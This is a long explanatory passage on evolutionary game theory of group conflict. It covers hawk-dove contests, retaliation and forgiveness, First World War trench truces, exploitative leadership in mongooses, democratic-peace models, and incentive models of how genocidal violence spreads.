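A single animal can look at its opponent's size, but counting a group is harder, especially a large one. Many animals judge differences in quantity relative to the quantities being compared, which is known as Weber's law, so a group of four can tell that it outnumbers a group of three more easily than a group of 40 can tell that it outnumbers a group of 39. Green and colleagues cite a study of free-ranging dogs that supports this.

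Even with an accurate count, a group may not know who would win. Lanchester's laws, mathematical models of battle developed around the First World War, describe two possibilities. If the larger group holds its extra fighters in reserve, its strength is proportional to its numbers. If all its fighters join in and several attack one opponent at once, its strength is proportional to the square of its numbers. A group of 30 facing 20 is then either 1.5 or 2.25 times as strong. If its chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength, that chance is 60% in the first case and 69% in the second. With V = 12 and C = 18, fighting a hawk breaks even on average at 60%, and 69% is well above that threshold.

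Members of a group also differ in strength and in what they stand to gain, and some may leave the fighting to others. This free riding can cancel out a larger group's advantage in numbers, so a smaller group that acts together may beat it. A rival cannot easily tell in advance whether this will happen.

It is also unclear who judges the group's strength. Members may each form their own view, or the group may follow a few individuals, as when female mongooses lead their groups into contests that mostly put males at risk. Suppose each of 20 members independently has a 5% chance of badly overestimating the group's strength. The chance of a mistaken attack is 64% if one member's attack is enough to draw in the rest, but close to zero if the group attacks only when most members favour it.

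## Retaliation, feuds and local truces

The models so far do not include retaliation for particular attacks. Opponents who meet repeatedly can retaliate, and the prospect of this can keep the peace between them, but retaliation can also turn a single mistake into a feud.

### Fighting back within a contest

Maynard Smith and Price included retaliation in their 1973 simulation, but their animals remembered only the current contest. The table lists the five strategies and their scores against a retaliator.

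| Strategy | Behaviour | Average points against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | makes only harmless moves and flees from a dangerous one | 29.0 |
| Hawk | fights dangerously until it is hurt or the opponent flees | −18.1 |
| Bully | attacks, but backs down if the opponent fights back | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | fights dangerously only in reply to a dangerous move | 29.0 |
| Prober-retaliator | retaliates, but also tries an occasional attack and continues if the opponent does not hit back | 26.9 |

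Retaliators settle contests with each other harmlessly, while hawks and bullies provoke fights and do worse as a result. Maynard Smith and Price therefore called the retaliator evolutionarily stable, "though Mouse does equally well". Maynard Smith pointed out a year later that this conclusion assumes two restrained contestants can settle a contest without a dangerous fight.

The tie with the mouse, which later writers call a dove, is a bigger problem. Given the tie, retaliation is stable only if a retaliator scores higher against a mouse than another mouse does, but both score 29.0. As long as nobody attacks, selection doesn't favour an animal that would fight back over one that would flee, so the number of mice can drift upwards by chance.

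Aggression becomes advantageous again once there are enough mice. According to the simulation's averages, prober-retaliators do better than the residents when mice exceed 7% of the population, bullies when mice exceed 25%, and hawks when they exceed 48%. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) describe in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* how a population of retaliators can drift past one of these thresholds, be invaded and later return to retaliation. They credit the detailed analysis to a 1979 paper by Zeeman. The 7% threshold is low, since, as Maynard Smith and Price noted, any real population includes young, sick and injured animals that cannot fight back.

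The tie also breaks when other strategies are present. Against a bully, a retaliator averages 57.1 and a mouse 19.5, so a few bullies can keep retaliation in use. A few hawks have the opposite effect, because a retaliator averages −22.3 against a hawk while a mouse still gets 19.5. Mistakes can also change which strategies survive. In a hawk-dove example in *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues, 2017), both strategies survive if everyone acts as intended, but at some error rates only one does.

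### Meeting the same opponent again

Suppose two gangs share a street corner peacefully, and after each encounter they meet again with probability δ. If one gang attacks, the other fights at every later encounter. When C exceeds V, the attacker then does best by yielding each time.

Sharing brings each gang V/2 per encounter, which adds up to V/[2(1 − δ)] on average over all encounters. An attack brings V once and nothing afterwards. Restraint is therefore at least as good as attacking if

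V/[2(1 − δ)] ≥ V, or δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 1/2, the gangs expect two encounters on average, including the present one. The size of the prize makes no difference, because a richer corner raises the gain from an attack and the value of sharing in the same proportion. C matters only because it makes the offender yield. If V exceeds C, the offender also keeps fighting, and restraint requires δ ≥ V/(V + C), which is two thirds when V = 12 and C = 6.

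The victim has good reason to carry out this threat, because the victim takes the whole prize once the offender yields. But the threat deters attacks only if both gangs expect the victim to fight and the offender to yield. If they expect the reverse, the attacker wins the whole prize at every later encounter, and no value of δ is high enough to deter the attack.

Under permanent retaliation, a single misunderstanding can replace an equal peace with one in which one side takes everything. Shorter punishments avoid this but deter less. If the victim fights only at the next encounter and the offender yields there, the offender gains V/2 from the attack and loses V/2 at that next encounter, if it takes place. One round of retaliation is therefore never quite enough to deter an attack. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54.

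### How one mistake becomes a feud

The best-known rule for repeated encounters is tit-for-tat, which starts by playing dove and then copies the opponent's last move. It won computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It has the same weakness as the retaliator, because any strategy that never attacks first does equally well among tit-for-tat players and can spread among them by chance, as Drossel explains in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*.

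Mistakes are a more immediate danger. The table shows two tit-for-tat players after player A attacks by accident, with V = 12 and C = 18.

| Encounter | A plays | B plays | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dove | dove | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | hawk, by mistake | dove | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | dove | hawk | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | hawk | dove | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | dove | hawk | 0 | 12 |

Each player is now retaliating for the other's last retaliation, and this continues until one of them makes another mistake. In hawk-dove, the alternation does no harm on average, because whoever is attacked yields and the two take turns winning. A second mistake can do much more damage. If B attacks at encounter 4 instead of playing dove, both play hawk. Each then copies the other's attack, so they fight at every encounter from then on, for an average payoff of −3 each.

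If mistaken attacks and mistaken restraint are equally likely, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its encounters at peace, half in alternating attacks and a quarter in escalated fights. Each player then averages 3.75 instead of the 6 it would get from constant peace. Making mistakes rarer does not change this long-run average, because feuds then start less often but last longer.

Forgiveness shortens feuds. If the victim of each attack lets it pass with probability q, a mistaken attack starts a chain of 1/q attacks on average, counting the mistake. That is three attacks when q is one third and ten when q is one tenth.

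Forgiveness also leaves some deliberate attacks unpunished. With q at one third, someone who attacks once and then accepts any retaliation gains 6 immediately and loses 6 with a probability of two thirds, for an average net gain of 2. In this version of hawk-dove, any chance of forgiveness gives an occasional attack a positive average payoff.

There is more room for forgiveness if peace is worth more than half the prize, perhaps because neither gang then has to post guards. Drossel gives a formula by Nowak and Sigmund for the best level of forgiveness:

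q = the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

As in the prisoner's dilemma, R is the payoff from mutual restraint, T from attacking someone who holds back, P from mutual attack, and S from holding back while under attack. The first expression keeps a gang from gaining by a single attack, and the second keeps it from gaining by constant attack. Nowak and Sigmund devised the formula for the prisoner's dilemma, but both conditions also make sense for gangs. If mutual restraint brings each gang 8 instead of 6, a gang can forgive up to half of all attacks and still meet both conditions.

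Drossel reports that forgiving players cannot thrive among many aggressive ones. Strict tit-for-tat must first drive out the aggressors, and then the more forgiving version can replace it.

### Truces in the trenches

The most famous application of these ideas is to the Western Front in the First World War. Opposing units there often reached unspoken agreements to limit the violence, which Tony Ashworth documented in 1980 using soldiers' letters, archives and interviews with veterans. Some units stopped shooting altogether, while others held fire at mealtimes or left certain areas alone. This "live and let live" system arose despite constant pressure from senior commanders to fight.

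Axelrod argued in 1984 that soldiers in the trenches of the First World War were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and were playing something like tit-for-tat. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, accept that many details fit his account. Soldiers answered breaches with limited retaliation. They showed how well they could shoot by firing at a harmless target, such as a barn. Experienced soldiers taught new arrivals the local rules, so a truce could outlast the soldiers who had started it.

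Other details fit tit-for-tat less well. Retaliation was typically three times as strong as the breach, whereas tit-for-tat calls for an equal response. Stronger retaliation may deter better, but it makes feuds more dangerous. If each reply does three times the damage of the attack before it, the expected total damage stays limited only if soldiers answer fewer than one attack in three. Breaches were also common, so soldiers had to develop ways of calming things down afterwards, which tit-for-tat does not include.

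Ashworth estimated that truces existed along the front about a quarter of the time, overwhelmingly between non-elite units. The basic theory does not explain why one sector had a truce while the next had none. Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that Ashworth's history explains the truces better without the game. They stress that incentives differed between elite and ordinary units and between infantry and artillery. For example, infantrymen persuaded their gunners to answer enemy shelling by shelling the enemy's infantry, who would then press their own gunners to stop.

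Axelrod's best evidence is the way many of the truces ended. Senior commanders began to order frequent raids on enemy trenches, which had to produce prisoners or casualties as proof. Soldiers could aim to miss when told to shoot, but they could not easily fake a raid. Headquarters also decided how large the retaliatory raids would be, so the men at the front could no longer limit their retaliation to calm a feud. One soldier wrote a story in which the Germans hand over a newly dead comrade so that the British can report a successful raid. Northcott and Alexandrova cite it as evidence that the men understood their situation without game theory. They add that truces broke down for other reasons, such as tunnelling under enemy trenches and friction between front-line and other troops.

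### What would a soldier gain by shooting?

Axelrod's account assumes that shooting at a passive enemy brought an immediate advantage, which soldiers gave up for fear of retaliation. In *Methodology as ideology*, Gelman (2008) argues instead that soldiers held their fire because doing so immediately reduced their own risk. Joanne Gowa made a similar criticism in 1986. In a post for Good Authority, a political science site, Gelman adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get their men to shoot.

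The disagreement is about which game describes the front.

| | Best choice if the enemy holds fire | Best choice if the enemy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | attack | attack |
| Hawk-dove | attack | yield |
| Assurance game | hold fire | attack |
| Holding fire is always safer | hold fire | hold fire |

If holding fire had always been safer, soldiers would not have needed to retaliate to keep a truce, and only orders from above could explain why three quarters of the front had no truces. In an assurance game such as the stag hunt, soldiers prefer peace but will fight if they expect the enemy to attack, so truces could exist in one sector and not in the next even if the soldiers in both had the same preferences.

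### A tipping point between truce and fighting

Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino (2026), in *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime*, model the front as an assurance game in which commanders punish truces. Units from two opposing armies meet at random, and each either holds fire or attacks. The payoffs are R, T, P and S as before (T is V in the paper). The model assumes that R > T and P > S, and that punishment reduces a unit's payoff by e whenever it holds fire.

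Let p be the share of choices that are truces. On average, holding fire then earns more than attacking by

p(R − T) − (1 − p)(P − S) − e.

With R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the advantage of holding fire is 3p − 1 − e, which is zero at p = (1 + e)/3. Truces spread until nobody attacks if p is above this tipping point, and attacks spread until nobody holds fire if p is below it.

| Punishment e | Tipping point | Units that must turn to attack to end a complete truce |
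|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | more than 67% |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | more than 50% |
| 1 | 2/3 | more than 33% |
| 1.7 | 90% | more than 10% |
| 2 | 100% | any |

Peace fails completely when e reaches R − T, which is 2 in this example. Becchetti and colleagues focus on this limit and suggest that commanders who benefit from continued war may deliberately raise e above it. But a truce becomes fragile well below that limit. At e = 1.7, it would survive if undisturbed, but it would end if a little over a tenth of units turned to attack.

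This suggests two ways for commanders to break a truce. Punishing soldiers for holding fire raises the tipping point, while ordering raids reduces how often units hold fire, bringing it closer to that point. Raids could therefore have ended truces even if the punishment had never changed. Once everyone is attacking, removing the punishment does not restore peace, because a unit that holds fire alone gets 0 while one that attacks gets 1. Units would first have to hold fire in at least a third of their choices again.

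The same payoffs may help to explain why elite units had fewer truces. If such a unit gets 4.5 from attacking a passive enemy, perhaps because it values its reputation, the tipping point is already two thirds without punishment, and a punishment of only 0.5 ends the truce.

Becchetti and colleagues assume that both armies always have the same share of truces. In a two-population hawk-dove game, this assumption would hide the most important result, which is that any difference between the sides grows until one side always yields. In the assurance game, differences shrink because restraint on one side makes restraint more attractive to the other. Without punishment, if half of one army's units hold fire, truces take over as long as at least about 19% of the other army's units do too.

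### Units that sometimes hold fire

Becchetti and colleagues give each unit its own probability of holding fire, anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the replicator dynamics, the average of these probabilities, p, changes at a rate equal to their variance times the advantage of holding fire. They replace the variance with p(1 − p), which they say holds for a broad class of distributions.

The shortcut, p(1 − p), equals the variance only if every unit either always or never holds fire. The variance is the average of the squared probabilities minus p². A number between 0 and 1 is larger than its square, so if some units hold fire only some of the time, the average of the squares is below p and the variance is below p(1 − p). The paper's formula for a unit's behaviour never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the shortcut always overstates the variance.

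If half the units hold fire 40% of the time and the other half 60%, the average p is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01. The paper's equation uses p(1 − p), which is 0.25, so it overstates the rate of change by a factor of 25.

The thresholds do not move, however, because variance is never negative. The direction of change depends only on whether holding fire has a higher payoff than attacking, which still switches at (1 + e)/3, and peace still fails at e = 2. The slower speed matters in a war because a front line may move or a unit may leave before a truce can spread. If no unit holds fire more than 60% of the time and none tries anything new, the average share of the time that units hold fire also cannot rise above 60%, even when holding fire has the higher payoff.

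### Does the Christmas Truce fit?

At Christmas 1914, German soldiers met British and French soldiers between the trenches and exchanged gifts, sang carols and recovered casualties. Becchetti and colleagues treat this as a shift to the peaceful state of their assurance game, which commanders then reversed by disciplining soldiers, transferring units and setting new rules of engagement.

An assurance game explains the meetings more easily than a prisoner's dilemma does. A soldier standing in the open was an easy target, and later retaliation by his comrades would not have saved him, so he had to believe that the men opposite did not want to shoot. The holiday could have helped create that belief on both sides at once, since everyone knew the date. The model of the commanders' decision does not explain how a truce begins, because it starts from a front that is already peaceful.

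However, a prisoner's dilemma can produce the same tipping point if the units expect to meet again. In this example, T rises from 3 to 7, so that a unit does better by attacking a passive enemy than by staying passive, and the chance of another encounter is one half. Some units always attack, and the others play tit-for-tat.

| Average total payoff to | against tit-for-tat | against constant attack |
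|---|---|---|
| tit-for-tat | 10 | 1 |
| constant attack | 8 | 2 |

A soldier now does better by matching his opponent's strategy, whether that is tit-for-tat or constant attack. This makes the repeated prisoner's dilemma an assurance game, and its tipping point is again one third. The sudden spread or collapse of truces therefore cannot show whether soldiers were tempted to shoot.

Better evidence would come from units about to leave the line, which had less retaliation to fear. A parting attack on a passive enemy gains 2 in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with T = 7 but loses 2 in the assurance game with T = 3. Experienced soldiers carefully taught newcomers the local rules, which fits the assurance game better, although they may also have wanted to spare their replacements from retaliation. But soldiers would have had less reason to demonstrate their marksmanship on barns if they thought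 the enemy had nothing to gain by attacking.

The commanders' response in 1914 leaves the same doubt. Becchetti and colleagues count transfers of units as part of the punishment e, but a transfer also separates a unit from the opponents it has learned to trust and ends its chance of meeting them again. The assurance game with punishment describes the events well if discipline ended the fraternisation, but if the transfers ended it, repeated contact was sustaining the peace, much as Axelrod supposed.

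## Who decides, who fights and who pays

The generals who punished truces in the First World War did not have to climb out of the trenches themselves. The basic hawk-dove game leaves out this difference because it gives the whole army one prize for winning and one loss from defeat. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* points out that evolutionary studies of war have rarely examined who influences the decision to fight and how their interests differ. Members who bear the risk may refuse to fight even when the group would gain, and leaders who escape it may start fights that leave the group worse off.

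### Sharing the prize but not the risk

Suppose a group of 20 people is contesting a territory worth 240, or 12 to each member. One more fighter raises the group's chance of winning by four percentage points. That is worth 9.6 to the group but only 0.48 to the fighter, who loses 2 on average through injury. Each member therefore does better by staying at home, even though the group would gain if he fought. Staying at home while others fight is called free riding, and if everyone does it, nobody defends the territory.

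The temptation is usually weaker in small groups. In a group of two, a second fighter might raise the chance of winning by 25 percentage points. With the same 12 at stake, that increase is worth 3 to him, more than the 2 he risks.

Some evidence from primates fits this. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that larger groups' home ranges overlap more with those of their neighbours, perhaps because larger groups defend their ranges less well. Aggressive encounters between groups are also less frequent in species where free riding is a problem. But large groups also need more land, which could cause the overlap even if every member fought.

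Group members may also value the prize differently. Theory predicts that if every member can enjoy the prize once the group has won, then in the extreme case only the member who values it most will fight (Rusch 2023, *The logic of human intergroup conflict*). This free riding should reduce violence between groups, so models of group violence have to explain why anyone fights at all.

### Why the biggest winner may fight hardest

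Gavrilets and Fortunato (2014), in *A solution to the collective action problem in between-group conflict*, let each individual choose how much effort to put into the group's fight. Many groups compete, and each group's share of the total success equals its share of the total effort:

P = X / (sum of all groups' efforts),

where X is the combined effort of the group's members. Member i's fertility is

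1 + BPvᵢ − cxᵢ,

where B is everything the groups are competing for, vᵢ is the member's share of what the group wins, xᵢ is the member's effort and c is the cost of a unit of effort. P also determines the group's chance of leaving descendants, and the offspring of successful groups replace the groups that fail.

If members share equally, a group's total effort settles at (1 + b)/c, where b is the average benefit per member. The total does not depend on group size, so each member of a group twice as large does half as much.

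Unequal shares change who does the work. The table shows the equilibrium for groups of two, with b and c both equal to 1.

| Dominant member's share of the prize | Dominant's effort | Subordinate's effort | Dominant's share of the pair's offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 75% | 2.0 | 0 | 25% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 0 | 27% |

A dominant who takes 60% of the prize does 70% of the fighting and has fewer offspring than the subordinate, but he would do worse by fighting less. If he cut his effort from 1.4 to 1, his share of the pair's offspring would rise from 40% to 48%, but the group's chance of leaving any descendants would fall by a fifth, so his expected number of descendants would drop by 4%. His real competitors are the dominants of other groups, who all make the same effort.

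In larger groups, most members may contribute almost nothing. In a simulation with eight males per group and steep inequality, only the top three contributed substantially. Members who are stronger, or who lose less by fighting, also do more than their share even when the prize is split equally.

Gavrilets and Fortunato expect hierarchical groups to outcompete egalitarian ones because total effort rises once some members stop contributing. In *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies*, Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik (2017) instead find that egalitarian groups are more likely to defeat despotic ones, other things being equal. In their model, males join an attack only if they gain from it. The disagreement probably depends on whether one dominant can make up for several absent followers, which seems easier in a shouting contest than in a battle with spears. Gavrilets and Fortunato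 note that more members will contribute if there is a limit to what one individual can do. They also mention eighteenth-century pirates, who were effective fighters although the captain took only twice an ordinary sailor's share.

Several animals fit the prediction about rank. High-ranking male chimpanzees go further into the edges of the territory on border patrols, and high-ranking female blue monkeys and ring-tailed lemurs do more to defend feeding areas. The human evidence is mixed. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, the most aggressive warriors had fewer children than other men, but among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia and South Sudan, men who took part in successful raids gained livestock and other wealth and later had more children.

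### Heroic and exploitative leaders

*Leaders of war* (Sankey, Hunt and colleagues, 2022) combines this kind of effort contest with the hawk-dove game. The model simulates 200 groups of 20. Each group has one leader, who alone decides whether the group plays hawk. Every individual inherits three traits: how often to play hawk as a leader, how hard to fight as a leader and how hard to fight as a follower.

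When two hawks meet, the group with the greater total effort wins and gains six births. The losing group suffers C deaths and the winning group suffers fewer. In both groups, members who fight harder are more likely to die. Groups also grow, split and exchange migrants. The simulation ran for 20,000 rounds, with 15 repetitions for each set of conditions.

Sometimes the leader fought hard while followers held back (heroic leadership), sometimes followers fought hard while the leader held back (exploitative leadership), and sometimes everyone fought hard. Large groups, frequent migration, rare encounters and a high C favoured heroic leaders.

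The leader's choice depends on what the followers do. If 19 followers each contribute a full unit of effort, a leader who joins them raises the total from 19 to 20. This changes the result only if the rival group's total is between 19 and 20. If the followers contribute 0.05 each, the leader can about double the group's strength, so joining is much more likely to decide the fight. It is also more dangerous, because the leader faces about half of the group's risk of death instead of a twentieth.

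In the simulation, leaders fought less than their followers when they had a larger share of the group's offspring, which contradicts Gavrilets and Fortunato on this point. The results may differ because fighting can kill a leader in the simulation, whereas effort lowers a dominant's fertility in the earlier model. A leader who would otherwise have many more offspring has more to lose by dying.

Leaders played hawk most often where followers fought hardest, with a correlation of 0.999 across 150 runs. Part of this correlation came from C, since deadlier fights made leaders more cautious and followers less willing to fight. But when Sankey and colleagues held C constant and changed conditions that affect followers, such as migration and group size, leaders still became more hawkish as followers became more willing to fight.

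In the simulation, leaders of large groups fight hard, whereas human leaders of large groups take fewer risks. In the US military, the risk of combat injury falls as rank rises. Gavrilets and Fortunato cite the high death rate of US Army lieutenants in Iraq as support for their model, but lieutenants are the most junior officers and typically lead patrols that someone else has ordered. Sankey and colleagues suggest that human leaders can stay at the back because they coerce or persuade their followers, which the simulated leaders cannot do.

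### When leaders choose and followers pay

In *Exploitative leaders incite intergroup warfare in a social mammal*, Johnstone, Cant and colleagues (2020) modelled a version of the hawk-dove game in which some members can start a fight that involves the whole group, and followers have no choice. The hawk share then depends on the leaders' own gains and losses. If a leader gains V_L from victory and loses C_L from defeat, it settles at V_L/C_L.

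Suppose the average member of a group of ten gains 12 from a victory and loses 24 from a defeat. If members shared everything equally, half of all groups would play hawk, a quarter of encounters would become fights, and each member would gain an average of 3 per encounter. Now suppose that a leader chooses each group's strategy, gaining 18 from a victory and losing only 20 from a defeat, while the other nine members split the remaining gains and losses equally. The hawk share rises to 90%, and 81% of encounters become fights. The leader gains an average of 0.9 per encounter, while each follower loses an average of 4.2.

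In *Theoretical model of exploitative leadership in collective violence in animal societies*, Johnstone, Thompson and Cant (2022) state that leaders' larger share of the gains or smaller share of the costs can, on its own, produce extreme aggression.

### Who starts mongoose fights

The researchers tested the idea on banded mongooses in Queen Elizabeth National Park, Uganda. According to the wildlife site Africa Geographic, they had records of nearly 600 fights involving 10 to 12 groups between 2000 and 2019. For 539 of these fights, they knew whether the females were in oestrus, the few days when they can conceive.

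Most mongooses spend their lives in the group where they were born, so the males around a female are often her relatives. All the females in a group come into oestrus within a week of each other, and the dominant males guard them closely. A female who leads her group into a rival group's territory can escape her guard during the fight and mate with an unrelated male. *Fitness incentives to male fighters undermine fighting performance in intergroup contests* (Green, Sankey and colleagues, 2025) reports that pups with fathers from other groups are heavier and more likely to survive their first year.

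Male mongooses do most of the fighting and suffer most of the deaths. In 20 years of records from 13 groups, Sankey and colleagues count 34 deaths from fights between groups, only four of them in winning groups. Rayner and colleagues attribute 20% of infant deaths with an identifiable cause to these conflicts. In the University of Exeter's *Female mongooses start battles for chance to mate* (2020), the biologist Faye Thompson says that the females who start the fights expose others to greater risks while doing little fighting themselves.

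Green and colleagues examined 197 mongoose pups, each conceived around the time of a single recorded contest, and found that rival males had fathered 36 of them (18%). They assume that all the matings with rival males took place during fights, because in 25 years nobody had seen mongooses from different groups mate at any other time.

The same study shows that oestrus cannot explain every fight. Of 261 contests with a clear winner, 142 took place when neither group was in oestrus, 104 when one group was, and 15 when both were. Mongooses also fight over food and territory, and the leadership model applies less obviously to those contests.

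Groups in oestrus won 62% of their contests against groups that were not. Their males may have fought harder to keep rivals away from the females, or the rival males may have stopped fighting in order to mate. The paternity data slightly favour the second explanation. Winning groups lost the paternity of 12% of each litter on average, while losing groups gained 10%, but a difference this large could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

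Young males have a particular reason to leave the fighting to others. The three oldest males in a group father about 85% of its pups, but younger males do as well as older ones in matings during contests. Free riding spares young males the risk of injury and gives them a rare chance to reproduce. These matings complicate the picture of males as victims. Males suffer most of the deaths in these fights, but as a class they lose no paternity, because another male fathers every pup that one male loses to a rival.

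A comparison with meerkats gives the theory some support. A dominant female meerkat is usually unrelated to her mate, so she does not need a fight to avoid inbreeding. Africa Geographic reports that such females tended to steer their groups away from rivals. Sankey and colleagues, however, expect meerkat leaders to start too many fights, because leaders take most of the benefits of winning. Two species are too few to show how much leadership matters, especially as mongooses and meerkats differ in many other ways.

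### Giving followers a vote

If leaders start fights because they gain more and risk less than their followers, giving followers a say should make groups more peaceful. This resembles the democratic peace hypothesis in political science, which holds that democracies start fewer wars than autocracies because the people who would suffer in a war can restrain their rulers.

Hunt, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of democratic peace in animal societies*, built this into the hawk-dove game. Every member favours hawk with some probability, and the group's probability of playing hawk is a weighted average of these. A leader's vote has a weight of 1 and a follower's a weight of Ω, between 0 and 1. If ε is the share of leaders, and leaders and followers favour hawk with probabilities P_L and P_F, the group plays hawk with probability

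P = [εP_L + Ω(1 − ε)P_F] / [ε + Ω(1 − ε)].

Two more numbers, d_v and d_c, describe how the group divides gains and costs. A value of 0.5 means equal shares. In the main example both are 0.55, so a leader gets 55 units of the prize for every 45 a follower gets, and bears 45 units of the cost for every 55 a follower bears. Leaders make up 30% of the group in this example, and C is twice V.

With 12 and 24 as the average member's gain and loss, this works out as follows.

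| | Gain from victory | Loss from defeat | Preferred hawk share | Encounters that become fights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 13.75 | 20.8 | 0.66 | 44% |
| Follower | 11.25 | 25.4 | 0.44 | 20% |

The preferred hawk share is gain divided by loss, and the last column is the square of that share. With these modest inequalities, groups run by leaders fight more than twice as often as groups run by followers.

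Leaders as well as followers would be better off if followers were in charge in every group. Leaders' average payoff would rise from 2.3 to 4.8 per encounter, and followers' from about 0.1 to 3.1. Leaders fight because other groups' leaders give way often enough to make fighting worthwhile, but the extra fighting uses up most of what they gain.

### Why leaders and followers take extreme positions

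Followers rarely vote for hawk as often as they want their group to play it. If other groups play hawk 66% of the time, a follower does better whenever their own group plays dove, so followers vote for dove more and more often until they always do. Leaders respond by voting for hawk more often, to bring the group back to 66%. No frequency of hawk play satisfies both leaders and followers, so at least one side ends up always voting for hawk or always voting for dove.

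| Weight of a follower's vote (Ω) | Leaders vote hawk | Followers vote hawk | Group plays hawk | Encounters that become fights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 0% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.22 | 100% | 0% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 52% | 27% |
| 0.54 | 100% | 0% | 44% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 44% | 20% |

Giving followers a little influence has no effect, because leaders can offset it by voting for hawk more often. Once a follower's vote counts for more than about 22% of a leader's, leaders can no longer fully offset it, because they are already voting for hawk 100% of the time. Above about 54%, followers get exactly what they want, and more influence has no further effect. They don't need equal votes because they outnumber leaders by more than two to one. If leaders made up more than about 42% of the group, followers would not gain full control even with equal votes.

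An observer who asked members for their opinions would therefore think the group was split between people who always want to fight and people who never do, even though the two classes' interests differ only moderately.

The effect of voting reverses if leaders have more to lose than followers. When both sharing numbers are 0.45 instead of 0.55, leaders prefer a hawk share of 0.38 and followers prefer 0.56. As followers gain control, the share of encounters that become fights rises from 14% to 32%. Hunt and colleagues call this "democratic war". Lions may be an example, because the females who lead territorial fights bear the risk while others hang back.

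### Does the model explain peace between democracies?

Strong statistical evidence links democracy to peace among human societies. Hunt and colleagues cite an analysis of 186 countries over 42 years in which this link was five times stronger than the link between smoking and lung cancer. The correlation does not show that democracy causes peace, however. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that economic development, free markets and shared interests account for the peace usually credited to democracy. Peace may also help democracies survive, since wars give governments reasons to concentrate power.

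The model also assumes that every group has the same political structure. Suppose one democratic group, run by its followers, is surrounded by groups run by leaders, which play hawk 66% of the time. Followers are willing to fight only when opponents play hawk less than 44% of the time, so the democratic group always yields. Its followers average 1.9 per encounter instead of the 0.1 they would average under a leader, but its neighbours take the prize whenever they play hawk. Real democracies have often fought autocracies, which suggests that their voters value the prize more than the model's followers do, or fear what will happen after they yield.

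For animals, the main difficulty is measuring Ω. Most research on shared decisions concerns where to travel or feed, and an animal that influences one decision may not influence another. Meerkats jointly decide when to stop foraging, for example, but the dominant female then chooses the burrow. Hunt and colleagues suggest estimating the other parameters by recording how groups share food, matings, injuries and deaths.

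### Making followers fight

In the voting model, a follower who opposes a fight still takes part once the group has decided on it. This assumption matters because Sankey and colleagues found that leaders become less aggressive when followers can hold back. A leader who wants to fight therefore has to change what followers gain or lose by obeying.

The man in the first example gained 0.48 by fighting but lost 2 on average through injury. He will fight if someone pays him a little more than 1.52, or threatens him with a penalty of that size for not fighting. Paying all 20 members of the group would cost about 30 per fight, while a threat could cost the leader almost nothing if everyone believed it and obeyed. Coercion is therefore attractive to leaders who cannot afford rewards, but it no longer saves them money if many people disobey at once and have to be punished.

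Leaders use both rewards and coercion to get people to fight. De Dreu and Triki report that among the Turkana in East Africa, organisers of raids promise reluctant men an attractive share of the spoils. Armies also use medals, promotions and propaganda, which cost less than plunder. Rusch cites evidence that American volunteers in the Second World War earned more decorations than conscripts, which may mean that they fought harder. But he also reports that "blocking detachments", units that threaten soldiers from behind to stop them retreating, harmed the coerced soldiers' effectiveness less than researchers had expected.

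### How organisers can spread genocide

Organisers of genocide can use the same methods on people who would not otherwise attack their neighbours. Rusch notes that researchers have begun to model how genocidal violence breaks out and spreads. A simple example with invented payoffs shows how organisers could start such violence.

Let a be the share of ordinary people who take part in attacks on a minority. Taking part brings loot worth 1 but costs 4 in danger and revulsion. Refusing costs 4a, because participants threaten and shun those who stay out. On average, taking part is then better than refusing by

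1 − 4 + 4a = 4a − 3.

Attacks spread only if more than 75% of people already take part, so fanatics who make up 30% of the population would attract no lasting support. If organisers promise participants the victims' houses, worth another 2, the tipping point falls to 25% and the fanatics are enough to draw in everyone else. A fine of 2 for refusing would have the same effect. If the reward or fine exceeds 3, a single participant is enough to start the spread.

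| Reward for taking part, or fine for refusing | Share of participants needed for attacks to spread |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| More than 3 | any |

As with the commanders' punishments in the trenches, withdrawing the incentive later does not restore peace. Once more than 75% of people take part, refusing is too dangerous. People may then attack without hating the victims and without having wanted the violence to begin.

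This process lacks the hawk-dove game's limit on aggression, because the participants do not fight each other and their victims may be unable to fight back. But loot can run out. If more participants divide the loot from the same houses, each gets less, and only pressure on those who refuse to join can keep the attacks going.

Rusch describes a model by Esteban and colleagues that addresses why organisers want a genocide, which the example does not explain. In the model, two factions compete for power, and the one in power can kill members of the other. The incentive to kill is greater in economies that depend on natural resources, and smaller where labour is more productive. It also rises when rulers have less freedom to seize resource income for themselves, so partial democratic reform could increase the danger. Data on countries and ethnic groups support these predictions, but only as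 correlations.

That model treats each faction as one player, so it cannot explain why ordinary members would carry out the killings. It also assumes that the victims are rivals for power, which was not true of the Jews murdered in the Holocaust or the Yazidis killed by the Islamic State group. Rusch suggests combining models of how genocide spreads with data on the local intensity of pogroms. If rewards and threats matter, participation should rise soon after organisers arrive in a district, even where hostility towards the victims was no greater than elsewhere. Propaganda could cause the same rise, so researchers would also need to know what the organisers offered and whom they threatened.

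## Why costly hostility can spread between groups

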